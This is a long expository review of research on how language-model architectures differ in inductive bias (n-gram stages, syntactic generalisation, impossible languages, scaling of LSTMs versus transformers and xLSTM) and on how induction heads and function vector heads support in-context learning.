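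On text from the lowest-order models, Pythia's error first fell and then rose, as we'd expect if the networks learned short-range statistics first and longer-range ones later. On text from higher-order models, the error never rose. Later in training, the error on the low-order text began to fall again. Belrose and her co-authors suggest that by then the networks could infer the kind of text from what came before. Their evidence is that, in the largest model, this second fall began at about the step when its predictions began to improve with position in the text. That improvement is a sign of in-context learning, which other researchers connect with the formation of induction heads.

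In the smaller models, the error on low-order text rose again near the end of training. The paper speculates that small networks overwrite their early n-gram knowledge, while large ones have room to keep it.

Even a fully trained transformer often makes the same prediction as an n-gram rule. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Timothy Nguyen (2024) built a large set of rules from counts in the training text, including rules that ignore some of the preceding words. The closest rule's top choice for the next token matched the transformer's in 79% of cases on simple children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia. Nguyen picked the closest rule for each context after seeing the transformer's prediction, so these figures don't show that the rules could replace the network.

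Recurrent networks go through similar stages. Chang and Bergen (2022), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, found that LSTMs and transformers both first predict words according to their overall frequency, then move towards two-word probabilities before their predictions become more refined. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) extended the comparison to Mamba and RWKV, two newer recurrent designs that train in parallel. Both designs and transformers followed n-gram probabilities of increasing length as training went on.

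The order of learning seems to depend more on the text than on the architecture. A pair of words recurs thousands of times in a corpus, while a particular run of ten may occur once, so learning the short patterns quickly reduces error for any network that can represent them. This is limited support for a shared bias. Two networks that pass through the same early stages can still end up using long contexts differently, and the copying experiments with Mamba and Pythia suggest that these two models do.

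### Word order and sentence structure

Local statistics leave out much of grammar, and architectures sometimes differ in how they handle that part. For *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages*, White and Cotterell (2021) wrote a small artificial grammar with six switches, each of which reversed the order of one kind of phrase, such as whether the verb came before or after its object. The 64 resulting languages expressed the same sentences and differed only in word order, which is impossible to arrange with real languages.

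The 64 languages differed in word order. LSTMs learned them all about equally well, while transformers clearly did better on some orders than on others. Neither pattern matched how common the orders are among human languages, so the transformers' preference doesn't make them more humanlike. The grammar was artificial and the models were small, and it's unclear whether such a preference would still matter in a model trained on a large part of the internet.

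Other experiments test which rule a network infers when two rules fit its training sentences. English speakers turn "The dog will sleep" into "Will the dog sleep?" A learner could conclude that the first auxiliary verb moves to the front, or that the main clause's auxiliary does. The two rules give different questions for "The dog that can bark will sleep." Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Will the dog that can bark sleep?", while moving the first one gives "Can the dog that bark will sleep?" If the training data leaves out sentences of this kind, the network's output on them shows which rule it is biased toward.

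McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?*, gave many recurrent networks this test and a similar one on verb tense. Every architectural detail they varied affected the outcome, including details with no obvious connection to grammar. For example, LSTMs generalised differently from GRUs, a similar architecture with slightly simpler gates. Only networks whose connections followed the sentence's grammatical tree consistently preferred the structural rule on both tasks.

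Whether a transformer learns the structural rule or the linear rule depends on how long it is trained. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and others (2023) kept training long after the networks had stopped improving on held-out sentences of the kinds seen in training. Many of the transformers then switched from the linear rule to the structural one, so an experimenter who stopped at the usual point would have concluded that transformers prefer the linear rule. Transformers of medium depth switched more reliably than very shallow or very deep ones.

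In these results, training time, depth, the training objective and the choice between two kinds of gate can each change the rule that a network learns. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that transformers have one syntactic bias and recurrent networks another. The results best fit the view that bias is not a single quantity.

Studies of subject-verb agreement show a similar pattern. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets carries are heavy", "carries" has to agree with "man" even though "cabinets" is closer, and "are" has to agree with "keys". Lakretz and others found in 2021 that LSTMs handled short spans but failed on some of the longer nested ones. A year later they found that transformers behaved more like people and performed above chance overall, but below chance in one key condition. Lampinen (2024) recounts both findings in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested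 Grammatical Structures?*

The largest of those transformers, GPT-2 XL, had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on far more text than the LSTMs, so we can't attribute the improvement to attention. The failure in the key condition was also not a fixed limit. Lampinen noted that the human participants had received instructions and practice, and that a larger transformer did well once its prompt contained a few examples.

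### "Impossible" languages

Some linguists believe that humans can learn only certain kinds of language. For instance, no known language forms questions by reversing the whole sentence, or places a word by counting four words from the verb. Linguists call hypothetical languages with such rules impossible languages. In 2023 Noam Chomsky and two co-authors argued in the *New York Times* that the biases of neural language models are fundamentally different from those of people. If so, these models should learn impossible languages as readily as real ones.

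Kallini and others (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 models on ordinary English and on altered versions of it. The models learned ordinary English most easily. Futrell and Mahowald, two linguists who co-wrote the paper, have since used this kind of result to argue that language models can inform the study of human language.

Someya and colleagues point out that comparing raw error across texts can be a misleading way to measure difficulty. Randomly shuffling a ten-word sentence can add as much as log₂(10!), or about 22 bits, of information that no learner could predict. A model's error will then be higher on the shuffled text even if it has learned everything there is to learn. Kallini's set included a random shuffle, but Someya and colleagues avoid this problem by using shuffles that follow fixed schemes.

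Tim Hunter (2025) raised a different objection in a reply titled *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*. One of the altered languages puts a marker for singular or plural four words after the verb, and the control language puts it immediately after the verb. The models learned the control more easily. But the comparison doesn't test whether models prefer rules about phrases to rules about counting, because "zero words after the verb" is a counting rule too. The result may show only that a short distance is easier to learn than a long one.

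*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) also argues that the ranking of languages from less to more impossible is arbitrary, because nothing measures how far each one departs from human grammar. There is no solid evidence about what people cannot learn, or why. Brain studies support a narrower claim, that activity in language areas is gradually suppressed when people process impossible structures.

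Later experiments went beyond English, with mixed results. *Anything Goes?* (2025) tested a small GPT-2 model on 12 languages from four families. The model usually learned a real language better than altered versions of it, but it did not learn real languages as a group better than impossible ones as a group. In a separate test with rearranged noun phrases, the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options for the next word) was sometimes lower for word orders that no known language uses. On a test of generalisation, though, it did better with the orders that do occur.

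*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reached the more negative conclusion that ease of learning does not consistently separate possible languages from impossible ones. It compared languages by the lowest perplexity reached in training and by the area under the perplexity curve, which is smaller when a model learns faster. On these measures, each real language resembled its own impossible variants more than it resembled other real languages, so English could differ more from, say, Finnish than from scrambled English. The models also often learned the impossible variant more easily than the real language.

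*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) goes further and argues that the ease with which language models learn even some impossible languages counts against them as accounts of human learning. It cites Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in which recurrent networks learned unnatural languages as easily as natural ones, and adds that language models need vastly more text than children do. The dispute continues, and Futrell and Mahowald published their reply to this and other commentaries in April 2026.

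Most of the mixed results make sense if the models favour languages that are predictable from nearby words. Shuffling destroys local structure and makes English harder to learn. Reversal barely changes that structure, so a reversed language should be only slightly harder, even though no one speaks one. Languages with a fixed word order should be easy to learn whether or not anyone speaks them.

Despite its size, this literature is of limited use for comparing architectures. Kallini and colleagues trained only transformers, as did *Anything Goes?*, while Mitchell and Bowers trained recurrent networks on other tasks. Someya and colleagues trained both kinds of network on the same altered text and found that the same versions were hard for both.

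### How much the kind of text matters

Comparisons of architectures on "language" usually use English prose, and the best architecture may differ for other text. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney and colleagues tuned a transformer's nonlinearities to one dataset and tested them on others. Nonlinearities tuned on clean encyclopedia text or Java code transferred best to other prose and code, while those tuned on English split into single characters did not transfer at all to English split into longer tokens.

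To check whether the tuned curves merely suited the vocabulary, the team repeated the tuning on the same tokens in scrambled order, which keeps the word frequencies but destroys the structure. The resulting curves worked very poorly, so the useful ones must reflect something about the text's structure.

Teney and colleagues found that tuning nonlinearities improved accuracy on school-level mathematics questions more when each model handled only one type of question. The gain was 1.3% when one model had to answer all 56 types, and typically between 3.5% and 7.5% when separate models each handled one. So the biases of a model trained on varied data are a compromise between those that would suit each part of the data. This may be one reason why different architectures perform similarly on large mixtures of text, although the study did not test recurrent networks.

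### A constant advantage or a growing one

So far we have asked what a network learns from a given text. We can also ask how much computation it needs to reach a given level of performance, and whether more computation narrows the gap between architectures.

Researchers usually describe the relationship with a power law. If C is the amount of computation used in training, the model's average error on new text is roughly

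$$L(C) = E + a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

E is the part of the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The rest, L − E, shrinks as C grows, and on a graph with logarithmic scales it forms a straight line whose height depends on a and whose slope depends on α.

If two architectures have the same slope, the computation they need differs by a constant factor. If one needs three times as much as the other to reach some level of error, it needs three times as much at every level. If the slopes differ, that factor changes as the error falls. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.10 for a transformer and 0.08 for a rival. Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/0.10), or about 1,000 times as much computation for the transformer, and 2^(1/0.08), or about 5,800 times as much for the rival. A rival that starts out needing three times the transformer's computation needs 17 times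 as much after one halving and 96 times as much after two.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares how much computation LSTMs and transformers trained on web text need to reach the same error. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as a modern transformer at one level of error, and 29 times as much at a lower level. This widening gap, within a single set of small experiments, suggests that the transformer's error falls more steeply as computation increases.

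They also built a "retro" transformer by undoing four improvements made since 2017, including changes to the nonlinearity and position encoding. It was less efficient than the modern transformer, but its scaling curve had almost the same slope. Swapping the optimiser Adam for SGD also changed the compute needed by a roughly constant factor. Of the changes they tested for scaling, only the move from LSTM to transformer clearly altered the slope.

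When extrapolated to 2017 budgets, the two lines differ by a factor of about 77, somewhat above earlier estimates of 20 to 60 from other methods. When they are extrapolated to 2023, the move from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352 out of a total improvement of 3,360 from all the changes the study counted.

The exact numbers are doubtful. The largest transformer had 29 million weights and the largest LSTM about 20 million, both tiny by current standards, and extrapolating over several orders of magnitude turns a small error in a slope into a large one. All the LSTMs had a single layer, though Gundlach and colleagues found that one layer beat two at both the smallest and largest sizes they tried. They also tuned the learning rate in the same way for each architecture, so the comparison wasn't obviously unfair to the LSTM.

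Other work disagrees on whether architecture affects the slope. Several earlier studies found that changing the architecture or optimiser hardly affects it, and some theorists argue that it comes mainly from the data. But in 2021 Droppo and Elibol found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs in models of speech sounds.

In a 2020 study by Kaplan and others at OpenAI, LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens. The gap in language may therefore come from the LSTM's fixed-size state, which is no handicap early in a passage, when there is little context to use. If larger models get more of their improvement from long contexts, the LSTM's disadvantage should grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found. This would connect the gap on ordinary text with recurrent networks' difficulty in copying.

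### A recurrent network that keeps up

A gap between transformers and the classic LSTM need not extend to every recurrent network. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a redesign of the LSTM. They trained 672 models with between 80 million and 7 billion weights, on up to 2 trillion tokens. The smallest was larger than any model in the study by Gundlach and colleagues.

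xLSTM predicted text better than the transformer when both used the same amount of computation, and this held as that amount varied by nearly five orders of magnitude. Small xLSTM models also kept improving steadily when trained on far more text than is efficient, which developers often do because small models need less computation to run.

Beck and colleagues have evidence that xLSTM's advantage over transformers comes from needing less compute rather than from learning better. For each compute budget, they looked for the model size that gave the lowest error. Among these best models, transformers and xLSTMs of the same size had about the same error, but the best xLSTM for a given budget was larger. The total compute for attention grows with the square of the text's length, while that for recurrence grows only in proportion to the length. With texts of 8,192 tokens, recurrence saves enough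 compute to train a larger network on the same budget.

On this evidence, the two architectures have similar biases, at least as measured by average prediction error. That measure is coarse, and Mamba's difficulty with repeating a passage did not show up in it. Few tokens in web text require an exact copy of something thousands of tokens back, so a model's failure to copy barely raises its average error.

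xLSTM, the recurrent network that keeps up with transformers, is also less like a classic LSTM than its name suggests, and somewhat closer to attention. The models in this study store values under keys in a matrix, much as linear attention does. Like state space models, they can train in parallel because they lack the nonlinear step between states that helps a classic LSTM with parity and similar tasks.

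The comparison may somewhat favor xLSTM. Three of the five authors work at NXAI, a company that develops it, and both architectures used a training recipe adapted from an earlier xLSTM model. The transformers followed the design of Llama 2, a 2023 Meta model with full attention in every layer. Newer transformers often reduce computation by limiting how far back attention reaches in some layers. xLSTM's lead seems to come from needing less computation, so a more efficient transformer would probably narrow it.

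### A prediction from 2020

In 2020, a commenter on one of Nostalgebraist's essays was about 80% confident that within three years models without transformers would perform comparably to the best language models of the time. One suggested route was to combine convolutional networks and LSTMs and improve the optimisation and regularisation. Nostalgebraist disagreed, pointing out that people had tried this for years before the transformer appeared and now had less reason to continue.

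Taken literally, the prediction was nearly right. It used the models of the time as its standard, and GPT-2, which the essay discussed, had 1.5 billion weights. In May 2023 Peng and others described versions of RWKV with up to 14 billion weights that performed about as well as transformers of the same size. Convolutional networks also did better than many expected. When pre-trained in the same way as transformers, they were competitive on a range of text tasks and sometimes better.

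However, the prediction was wrong about how this would happen. RWKV is a new design, and I know of no ordinary LSTM that reached that level through better optimisation. Gundlach and colleagues gave their LSTMs modern data and careful tuning, and still found a growing gap. If "comparable" means comparable to the best models at the deadline, the prediction clearly failed, since no model without attention was close to GPT-4 in 2023.

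The commenter argued that transformers succeed because they assume less about language, so their design isn't a real advance. About a year after his essay, nostalgebraist had come to partly agree. OpenAI's scaling studies made him think that LSTMs might behave like GPT-2 if they had much more data and computation, and that transformers were just a good default for the available hardware. The later measurements are compatible with that view, but an architecture whose disadvantage grows with every improvement may never be worth training, even if it could catch up in principle.

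## How induction heads work and how much in-context learning they explain

Transformers outperform LSTMs mainly on the later tokens of a passage. Their best-understood mechanism for using earlier text is the induction head, which copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues worked out how these heads operate in very small transformers. In 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Later experiments suggest that this depends on whether in-context learning means predicting later tokens better or learning a task from examples.

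### The circuit, step by step

Suppose a model has read "the cat sat . the", which is five tokens, and has to predict the sixth. "Cat" is a reasonable guess, because "cat" followed "the" last time. Two heads in different layers can produce this guess:

1. At every position, a previous-token head in an early layer attends to the position just before and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. At "cat" it writes, in effect, "preceded by: the". At "sat" it writes "preceded by: cat".
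2. An induction head in a later layer computes its query at the last "the" from that token, and its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. The query for "the" therefore matches the key at "cat".
3. The induction head attends to "cat", and its OV part raises the score of "cat" as the next token.

If the scaled score is 4 at the match and 0 at the other four positions, "cat" gets e⁴/(e⁴ + 4), or about 0.93 of the attention. In a longer text with 999 other positions at 0, the same score would give the match only about 0.05. It would need a score of about 9.5 to get 0.93 again.

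The circuit needs two layers because all the heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them adds to it. In the first layer, the stream at "cat" holds only the token and perhaps its position, so a key computed from it can't reflect that "the" came before. A one-layer model could learn to attend from "the" to "cat" and make "cat" a more likely prediction. But it would also do this in "my cat sat . the", where "cat" doesn't follow "the", and it would have to learn this separately for each pair of words.

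The two-layer circuit works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. An n-gram model doesn't generalise this way because its table comes from its training text and stays fixed, whereas an induction head in effect builds a small table from the prompt.

There are other ways to build the circuit. One is to match more than one token. In "the cat sat . the dog ran . the", both "cat" and "dog" follow an earlier "the", but a head that matches the last two tokens attends more to "dog", because it follows ". the". The transformers that Jelassi and colleagues trained to copy strings seemed to match the last five letters. Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of a different method in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds an earlier "the" and copies its position number to the current position. The induction head then attends to the position after it, so if that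 "the" was at position 1, the head attends to position 2. This version also needs two layers.

### A mechanism and a behaviour with the same name

Researchers use "induction head" in two senses. Elhage and colleagues described a mechanism, which they traced through the weights of a two-layer model without MLP blocks. MLP blocks make this kind of tracing much harder, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour instead. They showed the model the same sequence of random tokens twice in a row. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token the first time (prefix matching) and raises that token's score (copying). They used random tokens so that only the earlier occurrence would help predict the next one.

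Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, turn the first half of this into a number. They write the sequence as r₁ to r₅₀ and its repetition as r′₁ to r′₅₀. A head's induction score is then its average attention from each repeated token to the token after its first occurrence:

$$S = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

A perfect induction head would score 1, and a head that spread its attention evenly over all the tokens so far would score about 0.014. Real heads score anywhere between these values, so researchers usually pick a cutoff, such as the top 2% of heads in a model.

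A head can pass the behavioural test without using the two-head mechanism. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post written after six months of interpretability research at Redwood Research, argues that many people overlook this and so believe researchers have worked out how induction heads operate in large models. Even in the two-layer models, causal scrubbing (a way of testing proposed mechanisms) suggests that the two-head account leaves out much of what these heads do.

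The post also argues that a head's behaviour on random tokens is weak evidence of how it behaves on ordinary text. A head that normally does something more complicated may fall back on induction when the input contains no other useful pattern. The test can also miss heads that use context in other ways. In a comment below the post, its author reported that some heads in GPT-2 small depend heavily on distant text but have low induction scores.

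### The case that induction heads explain most in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones. They subtracted the average loss (the prediction error) on the 500th token of a text from the average loss on the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt call this the token-loss difference, to distinguish it from few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. A token-loss difference of 0.4 nats, a typical value for a trained model, means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, averaging on a logarithmic scale.

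They tracked 34 transformers through training, removed individual heads more than 50,000 times, and presented six lines of evidence:

| Evidence | Small models | Large models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Induction heads form just as in-context learning improves | Correlational | Correlational |
| Making induction heads easier to form makes the improvement come earlier | Interventional | Interventional, but weak |
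| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Causal | Not tested |
| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | Not used | A few examples |
| The known mechanism should improve prediction | Derived from the weights | Plausible extension |
| Large models behave like small ones on these measurements | Not applicable | Analogy |

The first line of evidence is a sudden change early in training. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the token-loss difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same window. The training loss also fell more steeply for a while, which shows up as a bump in the loss curve. One-layer models, which can't form the circuit, had no bump and never learned much from context.

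The changes in individual predictions also looked like induction. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models got much better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

However, a third change at the same moment could explain both. Olsson and colleagues raise the possibility that this is when a model first learns to combine heads in different layers, which may make many circuits possible besides induction. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, so two changes could appear simultaneous even if they happened at different times.

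The second line of evidence tests the connection by changing the architecture. They let each head mix the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \left(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\right)k_{j-1}$$

Here α is a learned number, and σ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. The key at "cat" can now include "the" without help from another head, so a single layer should be enough for induction. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that small models develop in-context learning once they can match on a preceding token. It is weaker evidence about what large models rely on after training.

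The strongest evidence comes from removing heads. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, nearly all of the token-loss difference disappeared. They did not run this test on their full-scale models. For small models with MLP blocks, they consider it only suggestive evidence that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, because the MLPs may also contribute by processing the heads' output.

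For large models, the argument depends on induction heads doing more than literal copying. Olsson and colleagues propose that some of them complete sequences by analogy, matching a token to a similar earlier one and predicting something similar to what followed it. In a model with 13 billion weights, they found a head that passed the random-token test and also helped to translate between English, French and German. As it processed a sentence in one language, it attended to the next word's counterpart in another. A different head handled lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and the second an animal or a fruit. At the colon, about 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the same kind.

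These examples show that such heads exist, but they don't show how common the heads are or how much the model depends on them. Olsson and colleagues called their overall case for large models preliminary and indirect. People who later cited the paper for the claim that induction heads drive in-context learning often left out that caveat.

### What has to form during training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied what delays the apparently sudden appearance of induction heads in two-layer attention-only transformers. Each input contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The model had to output the matching label. The labels changed at random from one input to the next, so the model couldn't solve the task by memorising which label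 went with which character.

At first the models learned only to choose between the two labels in the prompt, which gave them 50% accuracy. After a long plateau they formed induction heads and quickly reached 99.99%. To find out what caused the delay, Singh and colleagues fixed parts of the computation at their correct values from the start of training and watched how the rest developed. They call this clamping. It showed that three parts have to develop together:

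- the previous-token head, which must attend to the right position and copy what it finds there
- the match between the induction head's query and the key
- the copying of the label to the output

When all three parts of the circuit had to develop together, the loss stayed on a plateau and then fell suddenly. When two were already in place, the third developed smoothly. To see why, suppose a, b and c are the strengths of the three parts, and the circuit works fully when abc = 1. With a loss of ½(1 − abc)², the gradient that strengthens a has size bc(1 − abc). If all three start at 0.1, this is about 0.01, but if b and c are already 1, it is 0.9. So while all three parts are weak, each slows the growth of the others, and a improves about 90 times as fast once the other two work.

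Copying can be slow to learn, although most earlier work assumed it was easy and concentrated on the first two parts of the mechanism. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of possible labels, copying took much longer to learn but matching didn't. Increasing the number of character classes slowed matching instead. They suggest that a language model with a larger vocabulary may therefore form induction heads later.

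So how soon a transformer learns to copy from context depends on the data as well as on attention.

The experiments also showed that induction heads can be highly redundant. All eight heads in the second layer behaved to some extent like induction heads. Removing the strongest reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point, to around 98%, and removing any one of the others made almost no difference. The model also reached about 98% with the strongest head on and all the others switched off. If Singh and colleagues had only removed heads one at a time, they might have concluded that no head mattered much.

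The model did not need so many induction heads. Each second-layer head could learn the task when it was the only one active throughout training, though more slowly. The first layer had three previous-token heads, and any one of them was enough for at least one of the strongest induction heads to do better than chance. Even a tiny model, then, can contain several overlapping versions of the two-head circuit.

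### Removing induction heads from larger models

Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their largest models or measure few-shot accuracy. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, did both with Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They scored every head for prefix matching on repeated random tokens. In Llama, about 3% of heads scored at least 0.3, and some reached 0.98. They then replaced the output of each head in the top 1% or 3% with its average output. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

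One task was to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair of letters (X H X H) and "Bar" if they were random. In another, "Foo" meant a fruit followed by an animal and "Bar" a piece of furniture followed by a profession. Guessing gives 50% on both. With ten examples in the prompt, the models' accuracies in percent were:

| Model and task | Full model | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
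| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

Removing about ten heads from Llama lowered its score on repeated letters by 31.6 percentage points, about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. The widely quoted fall of "up to ~32%" comes from this result. With 3% of heads removed, the largest fall was 39.8 points. At that level, InternLM2 lost much less than Llama on both of these tasks, though it lost 36 points on a four-way version of the word-pair task.

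Crosbie and Shutova also tested the models on ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. In Llama, removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores eliminated 63.8% of this improvement when the task was classifying sentences as subjective or objective, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On film reviews, removing the high-scoring heads made the model do worse with examples than without.

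A final test left the heads in place but stopped each token from attending to tokens that had directly followed similar ones, such as the labels after earlier colons. In Llama, blocking this pattern in 1% of heads did about as much damage as removing those heads, and in InternLM2 it usually did slightly more.

These results show that heads with high induction scores matter for few-shot learning in at least two fairly large models. Crosbie and Shutova point out that the results can't rule out other mechanisms that also matter. It is also unclear what these heads contribute, because a head that attends to the earlier labels may not be copying one of them.

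### Heads that encode the task

Suppose a prompt contains "big → small, hot → cold, fast →". The answer, "slow", doesn't appear in the prompt, so copying can't produce it. The model has to work out that the task is to give opposites. In 2023, two groups, led by Todd and Hendel, found that a few heads carry a compact representation of such a task, called a function vector. Adding that vector to the model's internal state on a new prompt makes the model perform the task without examples.

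To find these function vector heads, researchers first average a head's output over many correct prompts for a task. They then shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer reveal the task, and put the averaged output in place of the head's own. The head's function vector score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer:

$$S_{FV} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{shuffled prompt, averaged output}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

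Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They took the top 2% of heads by each score. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores were related. Function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function vector score.

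This relationship makes simple ablations hard to interpret. If removing induction heads reduces accuracy, it may be because some of them also carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while leaving the top 2% of function vector heads in place, and then did the reverse. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads in this way did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still did a lot of harm, and the gap widened as the models got larger. In the smallest model, the two groups mattered about equally. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that function vector heads are responsible for most few-shot learning, and that Crosbie and Shutova's kind of experiment attributed the effects of heads with both properties to induction heads.

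In models with more than 345 million weights, however, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function vector heads did, although this gap narrowed with size. So the same heads can matter a great deal for one measure of in-context learning and little for the other. An earlier finding also suggested that the two measures capture different abilities. Olsson and colleagues found about the same token-loss difference in models of very different sizes, whereas few-shot ability generally improves with size.

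Yin and Steinhardt's comparison slightly favors function vector heads. They chose function vector heads for their effect on few-shot answers, and induction heads for where those heads attend on random tokens, so we should expect function vector heads to matter more for few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt partly addressed this by choosing the heads on one set of tasks and measuring accuracy on another, but the two sets contained similar kinds of task.

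The two scores also measure different parts of a head. The induction score depends only on where the head attends, and so on the QK part, while the function vector score depends on the effect of the head's output. A single head could attend to earlier labels in an induction-like pattern and output what they imply about the task. This would reconcile Yin and Steinhardt's results with Crosbie and Shutova's blocking experiment, since blocking attention to the labels would disable such a head whether it copied a label or encoded the task. The tasks also differ, because "Foo" and "Bar" appear in the prompt, so a copied label can be the right answer, whereas the opposite of "fast" has to come from what the model already knows.

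### Whether one kind of head grows out of the other

Induction heads may contribute to few-shot learning indirectly, by developing into function vector heads during training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight training snapshots from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function vector scores first had high induction scores, which then declined, and no head made the opposite change.

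Few-shot accuracy began to improve around when induction heads appeared and kept improving as function vector heads strengthened. Yin and Steinhardt therefore conjecture that the simple induction mechanism helps a model learn the more effective function vector mechanism. This conjecture doesn't account for the function vector heads that never had high induction scores.

Their other suggestion is that these heads kept doing induction but took on further functions, which would lower their scores on random tokens. They consider this less likely because function vector heads with low induction scores are still important for few-shot accuracy. Suppressing induction heads during training could help decide between the two explanations by showing whether function vector heads still formed.

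### Copying tokens and copying concepts

Literal induction works one token at a time, which is awkward for translation because a French word may be four tokens and its English equivalent two. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that language models have a second set of induction heads that copy whole words or names. They call these concept induction heads and call the ordinary kind token induction heads.

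Researchers looked for concept heads using words such as "waxwing", which one model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". In a prompt that repeated the word, they took a head's output just before the second occurrence and inserted it into a run on a prompt without the first. If this made "ax" more likely two steps later, and not just "w" at the next step, the head was probably carrying information about more than the next token. Heads that did this tended to attend to the last token of the word, where other research suggests that models gather its meaning. Token heads attended to the next token to be copied.

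Feucht and colleagues then removed each kind of head from four models with about 7 to 8 billion weights. The prompts listed ten words and then asked for a second list, such as their translations. In Llama-2-7B:

| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translations, synonyms and opposites | Accuracy fell | Little effect |
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little effect | Accuracy collapsed |
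| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |

The model could still copy English words after either ablation because both kinds of head can copy them. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia. With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7B often paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat, for example changing "in many cases have caught myself" to "have caught myself many times". Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

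Concept heads seem to represent a word's meaning independently of its language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of these heads from a prompt that translated a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to give the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. Inserting the outputs of function vector heads instead changed the output language but not the word's meaning. The two groups overlap, though, as the strongest concept head in each Llama model was also its strongest function vector head.

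This partly supports Olsson and colleagues, since large models do have heads that copy by meaning, much like the translation head they described. But they also suggested that the heads that copy literally are often the same ones that match by analogy, whereas Feucht and colleagues found little overlap between the strongest token heads and the strongest concept heads. A head's score on random tokens therefore poorly predicts whether it can copy meaning, and ablations that select heads by that score probably leave many concept heads in place.

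### How much of the 2022 claim survives

If induction heads were the main limit on few-shot learning, encouraging them to form should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this by mixing short copying exercises into the training text of models with 130 million to 1 billion weights. Each exercise was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. The exercises became rarer as training went on. The comparison models were trained on natural text alone, with the same amount of computation.

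The exercises produced more induction-head activity but no consistent gain in few-shot learning. At 1 billion weights, the best average on 14 standard benchmarks was 24.3 with exercises and 24.2 without. On simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing the next item in a list, the largest model did best without exercises. Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer still reduced few-shot performance more than removing random heads. The relative fall was largest in the models trained on natural text, which suggests that the exercises produced many overlapping induction heads that the models didn't depend on much.

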